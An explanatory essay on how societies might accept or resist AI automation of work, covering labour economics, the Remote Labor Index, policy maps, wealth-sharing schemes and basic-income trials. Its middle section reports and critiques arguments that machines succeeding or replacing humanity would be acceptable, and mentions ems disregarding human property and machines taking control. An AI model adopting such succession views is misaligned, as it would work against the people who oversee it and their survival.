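# Accepting or resisting automation when machines compete with people for work and resources

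## What people can do when machines compete for their work

Automation means using machines for work that people would otherwise do. In the past it mostly moved people into other kinds of work, from fields to factories and then to offices. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it worth planning for a future in which machines can do most paid work, including the jobs people would have moved to next. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions but here means AI that can do all economically valuable human work.

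Possible responses range from accommodation to contestation. Accommodation means accepting that machines take over human work and adapting incomes, ownership and institutions to it. For example, a country could let AI run its offices and pay every citizen a dividend from the profits. Contestation means trying to prevent, limit, slow or redirect the replacement of people by machines. It could be as narrow as a law that reserves one profession for humans or as broad as a worldwide ban on AGI.

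Much of what people propose falls between accepting automation and resisting it. A tax on firms that replace workers allows automation but makes it more expensive, and a government can pass the revenue to the people who lost their jobs. Steering leaves the technology in place but pushes developers and employers towards uses that keep people involved in the work.

Machines can compete with people for paid work and for inputs that both need. They compete for work when an employer compares a person with a machine and picks the cheaper or better one. They compete for inputs because compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run, takes electricity and land, which people need for their homes and food. A pensioner has no job to lose but would suffer if demand from data centres raised the price of power. Someone who has lost a job to a machine might live quite well on a modest payment if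 energy and food stayed cheap. A remedy for one problem can also leave the other untouched, since a law that keeps human teachers in classrooms would not lower electricity prices.

### Five economic ideas

**Displacement** occurs when people lose tasks, jobs or income because machines do the work instead. For example, a supermarket installs self-checkouts and needs fewer cashiers. **Reinstatement** is the creation of new tasks for people after machines have taken over older ones. The same supermarket starts selling online and hires people to fill orders. Whether workers as a group benefit depends on which process happens faster and on what the new tasks pay.

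The **labour share** is the part of national income that goes to people for work; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. A falling labour share doesn't by itself mean that workers are getting poorer. Suppose a bakery has $600 a day left after paying for flour and fuel, and $400 of it goes to the bakers and $200 to the owner. The bakery's labour share is two thirds. The owner then buys a machine that shapes loaves, the $600 becomes $900, and wages rise to $450. The bakers take home more than before, but the labour share has dropped to half.

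**Comparative advantage** means being able to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than others, even if the others are better at everything. Opportunity cost is what one gives up by doing one thing instead of another. Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour can type a batch of letters in one hour, while her assistant needs two. Typing them herself would cost her $300 of legal work, so she gains by paying him anything less than $150 an hour. The same logic suggests that people could still find something worth selling even if machines outdid them at every task. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a minimum wage level. If software types the whole batch for ten cents, the assistant cannot charge more than five cents an hour. Economists' models differ on how close actual wages would come to that.

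A **fixed factor** is an input to production, such as land, whose supply cannot grow through investment. When wealthy buyers discover a fishing village, nobody can add more seafront, so rents rise and a family may have to leave even though its wages have not changed. Owners of data centres could have the same effect when they compete for land and other inputs.

### Why a machine that learns new tasks is different

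A power loom can weave cloth but cannot sell it, repair itself or keep the mill's books, so when cloth became cheap and people bought more of it, mill owners had to hire people for the other work. A calculator does sums, but someone still has to decide which sums are worth doing. Both machines displaced people from one task, while people kept the neighbouring tasks and took on new ones that appeared later. Reinstatement depended on nothing else being able to do those tasks.

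David Wood (2024), in *Disbelieve?*, on his blog dw2, argues that AI removes this condition. He grants that technology has so far been good for employment overall. It displaced people from some tasks but made them more capable at others, and it expanded the economy, so firms hired people to meet growing demand. In medicine, for example, software may read the scans while doctors spend more time with patients. But nothing guarantees that these gains will continue to offset the displacement. Machine learning lets systems pick up skills from human practice, including a reassuring tone of voice, so they could also take over the "soft" half of the doctor's job. People will keep some work because their labour is cheap, such as washing cars by hand, but such work may be scarce and badly paid. A firm that profits from automation may spend the profit on more machines, and new occupations, such as robot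 repair, would also go to robots.

Wood concludes that most people will be unable to earn a sufficient income. This is a weaker claim than that there will be no jobs, and it is harder to rebut, because comparative advantage implies that people will have something to sell but doesn't guarantee them a sufficient income. His argument is weakest on timing. If machines need ten years to master each new task, people have ten years of work in it, and a steady supply of new tasks could keep many people employed. Wood allows that the full impact may come slowly or never.

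He also thinks an early wave has already arrived, and points to rising inequality and the growing share of income that comes from investments. That evidence is thin, since much besides automation affects inequality. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a policy report from the American think tank Brookings, finds no consensus on what AI has done to jobs so far, partly because the available trackers rely on indirect signs such as layoffs in occupations exposed to AI.

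The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson put more weight on how AI is designed. In The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), they accept that AI has a substantial capacity to displace workers. But they argue that it can also be "pro-worker", meaning that it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, by helping people take on new tasks and acquire new expertise. If they are right, reinstatement depends partly on what developers and employers choose.

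### How much paid work AI can do now

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct measure of how far AI can replace people at computer-based work. It contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. They include product models, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software on its own, gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

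The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the center, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, gave the agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for the newer Fable 5.2, so the best score has probably risen since.

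A score of 15.8% does not mean that AI could take over 15.8% of jobs, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to show, all of which are large parts of ordinary employment. The score can also understate AI's effect on work because it does not measure augmentation. An agent that does most of a project and saves the freelancer a day counts as a failure.

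Machines may not take over short jobs before long ones. On this index, the agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models finish in minutes some work that takes a person hours, such as coding or digital art, but fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its own employees. People also use AI for less than it can do. Researchers at Anthropic attribute this to legal limits, software requirements, the need for human checking and other hurdles. For example, AI could in theory speed up the authorising of drug refills, but they had not seen their own model doing it. In the freelance market, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports shifting demand and larger budgets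 for AI-related projects, which does not fit a simple collapse in that market. Studies of employment have found mixed results.

### Two maps of the options

Wood lists six responses to the Economic Singularity, a term he borrows from the writer Calum Chace for the point after which most people can no longer earn enough from paid work.

1. **Disbelieve.** Expect no such job losses in the foreseeable future, because earlier waves of technology created more work than they destroyed.
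2. **Accept.** Expect the losses, and secure a place among the few who gain.
3. **Resist.** Prevent the new systems from being developed or deployed at scale.
4. **Steer.** Automate the tedious tasks and use AI to augment people in the meaningful ones.
5. **Simplify.** Live with less, somewhat as the Amish do, and let the rest of society have the machines.
6. **Enhance.** Change how society shares out what the machines produce.

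Wood's "accept" is much narrower than the accommodation it seems to suggest. A person who accepts learns the tools, perhaps buys shares in the right companies, and changes nothing for anybody else. Wood thinks few people would admit to this. He warns those who accept that their skills may go out of date too, and that they may end up rich inside a surveillance state built to keep everyone else out. He then borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose a society before knowing their place in it. Few would choose a society where 995 people in every thousand fall behind over one where everybody lives well. But Wood concedes that this choice exists only if the second society is possible, and that "accept" becomes an option again if it isn't.

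Wood objects to resisting mostly because of its cost. Societies do sometimes refuse profitable things, as when they took children out of factories. But by then newer machines had made children's small fingers less useful and the economy needed educated workers, whereas the gains from robots are still growing. Refusing robots would make healthcare, among much else, more expensive and worse. Steering has the same drawback in a milder form, and rivals abroad who automate fully can undercut anyone who holds back. A community that chooses to simplify cannot pay for outsiders' medicines if it makes nothing they want. Wood chooses the remaining option, "enhance", which is the closest of the six to accommodation.

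Brookings sorts policies into four groups by what they do for workers. Brakes slow the automation of labour, which gives people more time to respond. Steers influence the choices of employers and workers. Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose income. Shifts change the role of paid work or the ownership of the wealth that AI creates.

| Wood's response | Nearest Brookings category | Examples from Brookings |
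|---|---|---|
| Disbelieve | None | |
| Accept | None | |
| Resist | Brakes | Illinois laws against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals |
| Steer | Steers | New York bills to tax firms that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from them |
| Simplify | Shifts, loosely | A shorter working week |
| Enhance | Buffers and shifts | Wage insurance, a right to retraining, public wealth funds |

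The table has gaps for disbelief and "accept." Brookings rules out disbelief by taking the potential for large-scale disruption as a premise, and "accept" is a private plan that no legislature could enact. The nearest public equivalent would be a campaign to move workers into nursing and the building trades, which Brookings counts as a steer. "Simplify" fits badly because a shorter week is a way of living with the machines, whereas Wood's simplifiers want to do without many of them.

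The "brakes" Brookings wants would slow the replacement of people while firms go on adopting AI, whereas Wood's resisters would stop the technology itself. Existing brakes are even weaker. Many of the recent state laws require a human to make certain sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance claims, but Brookings points out that relatively few people have ever made such decisions for a living. These laws may protect the public well enough, but they cannot protect many jobs.

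Taxes can fit more than one category. Brookings classes the New York bills as steers. It also mentions the "robot tax" that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested nearly a decade ago. That tax was meant to slow automation and pay for retraining, so it would act as a brake and also fund a buffer.

Wood asks his readers to pick one response, while Brookings recommends all four kinds of policy together. Combining them is sensible up to a point, since a brake on automation can allow time to set up a wealth fund. But the aims also conflict, because an effective brake reduces the output that the fund would share out.

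Both maps cover jobs and income but not the competition over energy and land. They also have no category for people who would refuse automation even if it made everyone rich, because they fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them step by step. These people would come under "resist", but Wood's objections to resisting concern the price and quality of goods, so they don't address this fear.

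## The case for letting automation run its course

Some people think workers and governments should not resist automation at all. They argue that earlier machines raised living standards, that a delay would mean more deaths and less wealth, and that people who own capital, land or shares could prosper even if wages collapsed. A few would also accept machines replacing humanity altogether.

Several of the boldest recent statements of this case come from people with money at stake. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that sells simulated tasks that AI developers use to train their models. David George is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested billions in AI. Their essays state positions and are not evidence of what automation will do, though their arguments may still be sound.

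### Two centuries of rising living standards

For most of the past 7,000 years, the world economy doubled about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, it came to double about every 15 years. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Workers shared in the growth. When Hanson wrote, about two thirds of all income in rich countries went to wages.

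Farming is the best-known example. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, notes that roughly a third of American workers had farm jobs in the early 20th century, and only about 2% did by 2017. Meanwhile, farm output almost tripled, and people who would once have farmed went to work in factories, shops, offices and hospitals. A law against tractors might have saved farm jobs for a while, but it would have kept those people from moving to other work.

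George thinks that anyone who predicts permanent mass unemployment commits the "lump-of-labour" fallacy of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. The economist John Maynard Keynes expected automation to shorten the working week to 15 hours. Instead people wanted more things, and providing them took more work. When food gets cheaper, for example, families spend more on housing, health and travel. New jobs are also harder to foresee than lost ones. In 2000 it was easy to guess that the internet would hurt travel agents, but hardly anyone could have predicted an industry that moves companies' data to the cloud.

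Travel agents are a weaker example than George suggests. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, while average pay in the trade has risen from 87% to 99% of the overall average. George concludes that those who left found other work and those who stayed did better. But his evidence that the leavers found work is the national employment rate, which would barely change if all of them were still unemployed. Average pay would also have risen if the worst-paid agents lost their jobs first.

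A bigger problem, which Wood points out, is that machines may do the new work too. Hanson illustrates how that could happen by comparing tasks to a landscape, with the most human ones, such as gourmet cooking, on the high ground, and machines to a rising sea. Each rise floods some tasks, and people lose that work, but the tasks that are still dry become more valuable. When machines took over most car assembly, designers earned more because a good design now sold in huge numbers, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less.

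So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. Hanson warns that this could change if a small improvement in machines let them take over most of the remaining human tasks at once. Tractors and electric motors never did that, so their history cannot settle what would happen. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that AGI would make labour "optional for the economy" and would not be another Industrial Revolution.

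George also cites research that finds little change in total employment so far. In one paper, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The main exception is young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The overall figures are consistent with George's view, but they would look much the same if AI were just not yet capable enough to replace most workers.

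Lichtenberg also worries about relying on the optimists, who expect workers to find new roles eventually. If governments follow their advice and the optimists are wrong, millions of people will lose their jobs and fall back on a safety net that nobody designed for them. That is a reason to prepare for job losses, which a government can do without slowing automation.

### What a delay would cost

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. By this reasoning, if a cure arrives in 2040 when it could have arrived in 2035, everyone who dies of the disease in those five years dies because of the delay. They also call full automation inevitable, but that alone would not make it good. Tech Newsday's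 *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that when someone asked Barnett whether automating all labour was ethical, he said that if society became much wealthier, that would outweigh the harm of people losing their jobs.

The lost wealth could be large too. If automation raised a country's growth rate from 2% to 10% a year, its economy would be about 2.6 times its original size after ten years, compared with 1.2 times without automation. A country that delays automation can still get rich later, but people who die in the meantime won't benefit.

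The main counterargument is that AGI might kill everyone. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that preventing human extinction is far more valuable than speeding up progress, because extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future people from living. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) replies that people almost never base other decisions on effects over billions of years. He prefers to count the benefits to people alive today.

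But the risk of extinction matters even if only people alive today count. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, generously, that AGI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, so a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of more than 0.075 points would be enough. A delay that didn't reduce the risk at all would only lose lives. So to decide whether to hurry, people need to know how much a delay would reduce the risk, as well as how many lives it would lose.

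Bostrom now gives more weight to what is lost by waiting. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, in his newer paper on timing he favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn a lot about safety from studying the actual system. Very long delays are rarely best unless the initial risk is extremely high. Barnett's support for speed is also conditional, since he considers acceleration morally acceptable as long as adequate safety measures go with it.

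Finding cures also may not require automating every job. An AI that discovers drugs would save lives whether or not another AI replaced cashiers. Barnett and colleagues would answer that invention depends on many supporting industries, and a new drug does need factories and trials. Even so, the deaths caused by delay are a much better argument for automating medical research than for automating shops.

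### Living on capital when wages collapse

If the historical argument fails and wages collapse, people could still live well by owning enough of what the machines use or produce. Hanson modelled how wages could first rise with better computers and then fall in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His later *Spectrum* article describes who would be rich afterwards.

Hanson expects the first human-level machines to be whole-brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains, scanned in enough detail to behave like the originals. The first might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. Investors would therefore copy the most productive ems in huge numbers, and competition among the copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them. An em would earn just enough for the rent on a tiny body, a few watts of power,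 an occasional spare part and a network connection, which is too little for any human to live on.

Humans who owned land, or businesses that built, maintained or supplied machines, would do very well. Hanson expects their wealth to grow about as fast as the economy, which might double every month or even every week. Even a small part of that wealth should let people live comfortably.

An IMF article (2016) explains how the same machines could make owners richer and workers poorer. A warehouse is more useful with robots to stock its shelves, so as robots multiply, investors build more warehouses, which keep additional robots productive. The two kinds of capital grow together and need less and less labor. Output keeps rising while wages fall in absolute terms, not only as a share of income.

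Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, summarized Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots" in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*. The economist Julian Simon argued that human ingenuity makes people steadily better off even as their numbers grow, while Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until most people have only enough to survive. Ems would face Malthus's outcome because anyone could copy them until their wages only just covered their costs, but humans would prosper as Simon predicted because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

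In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson hoped that humans would become the "retirees" of the em economy. Caplan thought it silly to pity humans for being idle, since nobody pities General Motors shareholders for not assembling cars themselves. But he doubted that ems would respect human property for long.

Caplan's slogan is about humans as a group, and a group average can hide large differences between households. For example, two households might each earn $60,000 a year in wages, but one has $200,000 in an index fund while the other rents its home and has no savings. Machines might then cut both households' wages by 90% while the economy and share prices double in a year, which is slow by Hanson's standards.

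| | Household with savings | Household without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $200,000 | $0 |
| Wages before | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total income before, with a 5% return | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Wages after | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total income after, with a 100% return | $206,000 | $6,000 |

Average income rises from $65,000 to $106,000, even though the household without savings loses nine tenths of its income. Falling prices would help that household, but perhaps not with the rent, since machines can't make more land.

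Even the household with savings is safe only if the boom brings very high returns and arrives soon enough. If its fund went on earning 5%, its income would fall to $16,000, and it would need a return of 32% to get back to $70,000. If wages collapse a few years before the boom arrives, the family may have to sell its shares to buy food.

When Caplan's post first appeared on Econlib (2011), one reader objected that most people don't have much land or capital, let alone vast numbers of robots, and would struggle to get any. Hanson accepts this point in Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, writing that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages and might starve without charity or insurance.

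Hanson's remedy is a kind of insurance made by splitting an investment in two. A seller divides a $100 share in a global fund into two claims. One turns into the share if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date, and the other does if they don't. Only one will pay out, so together they are worth $100. If investors think mass job loss has a 1% chance, the claim that pays in that case should cost about $1. Workers would buy those claims, and investors who think mass job loss is unlikely would buy the others. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year.

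The plan is cheap, but $300 at those odds buys a single payment of $30,000, or one year's pay. A family that never worked again would need far more cover, or the enormous investment returns that Hanson expects. He also suggests that the plan pay out only if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, so a decline over twenty years would pay nothing. He admits that he has yet to persuade anyone who tells him they worry about AI to set the scheme up.

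A more direct answer is to give workers a stake before they lose their jobs. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* recommends that employees own shares in their firms, hold stock options or receive part of their pay from profits. Timing would be crucial. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people today can sometimes work their way far above the wealth they started with, but that this would become much harder once labour was worth little.

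The founders of Mechanize expect even people without capital to prosper. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett gives a one-in-three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years. He notes that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity instead. Mechanize's *Life after work* compares humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, while citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. In this comparison, trillions of digital workers would take the migrants' place, and all of humanity would live like the citizens.

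The comparison shows that a small group can live very well from other people's work. But Qatari citizens receive their pensions because the government pays them, largely out of gas revenue, and the migrants who do most of the work get few of these benefits. The household without savings would benefit as the citizens do only if its government decided to share the proceeds of automation with it, so for that household the case for non-resistance depends on such a policy.

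### Machines as humanity's heirs

Everything so far assumes humans would still be around to enjoy the wealth. Some writers think machines could replace humanity and that this would be acceptable, or even good.

The best-known image of this view comes from *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring. They would learn from human culture, outgrow their makers and eventually carry on without them. Parents don't usually feel defeated when their children become more capable than they are, and Moravec thought people could feel the same about machines.

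In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and that person's descendants, and he argues that for at least the past ten thousand years most of that has been culture and not DNA. He says developers are now teaching AI systems to value human things such as friendship, music, law and democracy, and that those systems will tend to pass these values on when they help build new ones. He compares hostility towards AIs to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people who settled in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

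Hanson is right that descent doesn't require shared DNA, since an adopted child can carry on a family's ways. But natural selection explains which instincts spread, not what people should care about, and using contraception is not a moral error. His argument also depends on machines inheriting human values, which people who fear AI doubt. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that AIs would be the descendants of very few people. Few people would be consoled to learn that a single family from a different culture would be the ancestor of all future life on Earth.

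Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training machines through trial and reward), made a similar argument in his 2023 talk *AI Succession*. He called the handover from humans to AI inevitable and urged people to prepare for it instead of fearing it. Others are more selective about what should take over. The podcast The Trajectory has an interview series called *Worthy Successor* about which kinds of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future.

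In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would see building them as humanity's highest purpose. "Terrans" would see it as a threat to the species and would feel forced to attack before the machines became too powerful to stop. He thought the war could kill billions. This is speculation, and nothing like it has happened. In his scenario, humans fight each other because one group has made a decision for everyone.

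### Butler's war on the machines

Samuel Butler, an English writer who kept sheep in New Zealand, was a forerunner of the Terrans. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, he published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves as animals do, with people selecting the useful ones as nature selects the fit. He compares the way small watches replace large clocks to the way smaller reptiles replaced giant ones. He argues that people are creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves.

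For most of the letter, Butler calmly predicts that humans will be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and will probably be better off for it. He expects machines to treat people kindly because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Then he abruptly calls for "war to the death" and demands the destruction of every machine. He adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, it only proves that people are already slaves.

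When Samuel Butler expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he denied this. He called the theory that machines would supplant humans "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "without a particle of serious meaning", to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense sound plausible. His real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an 18th-century defence of Christianity. He hinted at this in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he complained that no reviewer had guessed which book he meant.

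This is strong evidence that he was joking, but he was apologising to a man he admired, so he had reason to play down anything serious in the idea. *Notes on the Argument-Structure of Samuel Butler’s ‘Book of the Machines’* supports the satirical reading. Others have taken him seriously. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* presents the letter as a straightforward warning, and Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, cited *Erewhon* when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. *Irony with a Point* discusses whether Turing was joking too.

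Butler's letter is therefore poor evidence that anyone in 1863 wanted to smash every machine. We can still judge its reasoning, whatever he meant by it. Its reassurance has aged worst, because Butler expected machines to be kind as long as they needed human labour, and full automation would end that need.

### Would human extinction matter if machines lived on?

The main moral objection to succession is that its supporters treat the end of humanity as a small loss. Caplan raised this with Hanson in another post on Econlib (2016), asking him to score futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which people never build AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to a future with ems, and lowered the score only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year after the ems arrived. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and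 that even an infinite number of ems would not make up for it.

Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge loss if the whole future is immensely valuable. That is fair, but he still rates a world that builds ems and loses humanity a year later (4.9) far above one that never builds them (2). He also accused Caplan of caring what minds are made of. His objection was that an em that thinks and feels as its human original did should not count for less because it runs on a computer.

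This reply works only if the machines have experiences. Caplan doubts that they would, and in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* he asks why a mere simulation would be conscious. An exact copy of a human brain is at least a reasonable candidate for consciousness, but the case is weaker for a machine that shares only some training data with people. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accuses the founders of Mechanize of believing that AIs deserve moral concern simply because they have goals, and therefore of welcoming succession by arbitrary machines.

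If the machines were conscious and happy, it would be good that they exist, but humans wouldn't have to make way for them, any more than parents have to die because they had a child. Those who favor letting machines succeed humans can answer that nobody need die early, because people could hand over power gradually through law and trade. Even a peaceful handover, though, would wrong people who wanted humanity to keep control and never agreed to give it up.

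Succession is also hard to reconcile with the argument against delaying AI. Barnett wants to accelerate AI for the sake of the billions of people alive today, and a succession that killed them would deprive them of the longer lives he hopes for.

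## The case for accepting automation and sharing its proceeds

Supporters of accommodation would let machines take over human work on condition that everyone gets a share of what the machines produce. They concede that wages may fall far and that many households own almost nothing. They would address both problems with taxes, payments and public ownership, preferably set up before anyone needs them.

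In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that automation increases what an economy can produce, so the winners gain more money than the losers lose. The winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, but markets don't make them do so. Korinek and Stiglitz think economists have been too quick to say that everyone *can* gain without explaining how.

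### Why the winners could afford to pay

In their model, an economy combines capital (buildings and equipment, say) with labour, and labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, a machine can replace a person perfectly. The owner of an extra machine worker keeps the output it adds. The extra worker also makes labour more plentiful relative to capital, so existing labour earns less and capital earns more, by exactly the same amount at the margin.

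Suppose a town of 100 workers produces $10 million a year, half of which goes to the workers and half to the owners of the buildings and equipment. Then machines arrive that can do the work of 300 more people. If labour and capital still each receive half of the output, and nobody has yet put up new buildings, output doubles but wages halve.

| | Before | After | After a $2.5 million tax on building owners |
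|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers | $5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Owners of buildings and equipment | $5 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Owners of machines | $0 | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Total | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |

The machine owners have to pay for their machines, but the building owners did nothing to earn their extra $5 million. The town can therefore tax half of it, restore every worker's income and still leave the building owners better off than before.

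Korinek and Stiglitz also see compensation as a replacement for insurance that nobody could buy, partly because insurers can't write a contract about something that hasn't been invented yet. If people could have insured themselves before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the inventors would now be paying the workers under contract. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that cover is expensive now because the danger is already real. Hanson's insurance plan in Overcoming Bias relies on cover still being cheap. Even if he is right about the price, workers would have to pay it, including the poorest workers, who need cover most.

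### When everyone can gain

The town's tax worked because it cost nothing to collect and nobody changed their behaviour to avoid it. Real taxes do change behaviour, and if the tax needed to compensate workers reduced output by more than automation had added, someone would end up worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz think workers in that position would be rational to oppose the machines, as the Luddites did in the English textile trade.

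Much of the case for sharing automation's proceeds depends on finding a tax that doesn't discourage production. A tax on land fits, because landlords can't respond by making less land. So does a tax on an unexpected windfall from something the owner built years ago. Bill Gates probably wouldn't have worked any less on Microsoft if he had known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. But it is hard to tell old capital from new. If a town also taxed buildings that went up after the machines arrived, or if investors expected it to, fewer people would build.

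Where direct payments are impossible, governments could shorten patents. This would bring cheap machine-made goods to consumers sooner, but would also reduce innovation somewhat. Alternatively, governments could keep patents long and pay workers from a tax on capital, which works as long as the tax doesn't drive away too much investment.

Displaced people must also be able to move. Korinek and Stiglitz cite American farming before the Great Depression as a warning. Better methods cut food prices and farm incomes, but farmers couldn't borrow enough to move to the cities. They stopped buying what the cities made, so farmers and city workers both ended up worse off. Many economists blame the Depression mainly on bank failures and monetary policy, but the mechanism is plausible even if it played only a small part.

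### Insurance for people who change jobs

Wage insurance, the cheapest form of accommodation, makes temporary payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI and have to take lower-paid ones. The American think tank Third Way wants the federal government to offer it, The Hill reports.

Suppose an insurance scheme covers half of workers' lost pay for two years. An accountant whose pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year. If a million people a year made similar claims, the scheme would cost about $20 billion a year, or $125 for each of America's roughly 160 million workers. Employers and employees could fund it through payroll contributions, as with other social insurance. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings, October 2026) sets out the details and costs of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. This kind of insurance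 can fairly be called affordable as long as most claimants soon find other work.

Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, object that earlier programmes to help people between jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. They also fear that bigger safety nets would leave millions of workers idle. The second objection applies less to wage insurance than to most programmes, since people have to take a job to get it. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends designing and piloting wage insurance because forecasts about AI and jobs disagree so much.

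Wage insurance helps only people who find another, lower-paid job, so an accountant who never finds one gets nothing from it. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that displaced workers also stop contributing to all forms of social insurance, perhaps just as they start to claim. Insurance of this kind can get people through a transition, but it can't support a population that has permanently stopped working.

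### What happens when people get $1,000 a month

A universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone the same amount whether or not they worked. Taxes would normally fund it, so it depends on the government still finding enough income to tax, but not on anyone finding a job.

Smaller versions have produced plenty of evidence. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots were randomised. Randomisation lets researchers separate the effect of the money from differences between the people who got it and those who didn't.

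The OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois is one of the largest and most detailed studies of guaranteed income (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). It followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year. A lottery gave 1,000 of them an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison. The researchers combined surveys with employers' records and a phone app on which people logged their time, and 96% of participants answered the final survey.

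According to the 2026 revision of the results, people who got the larger payment worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients' labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and their individual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so its total income still rose by about 72 cents.

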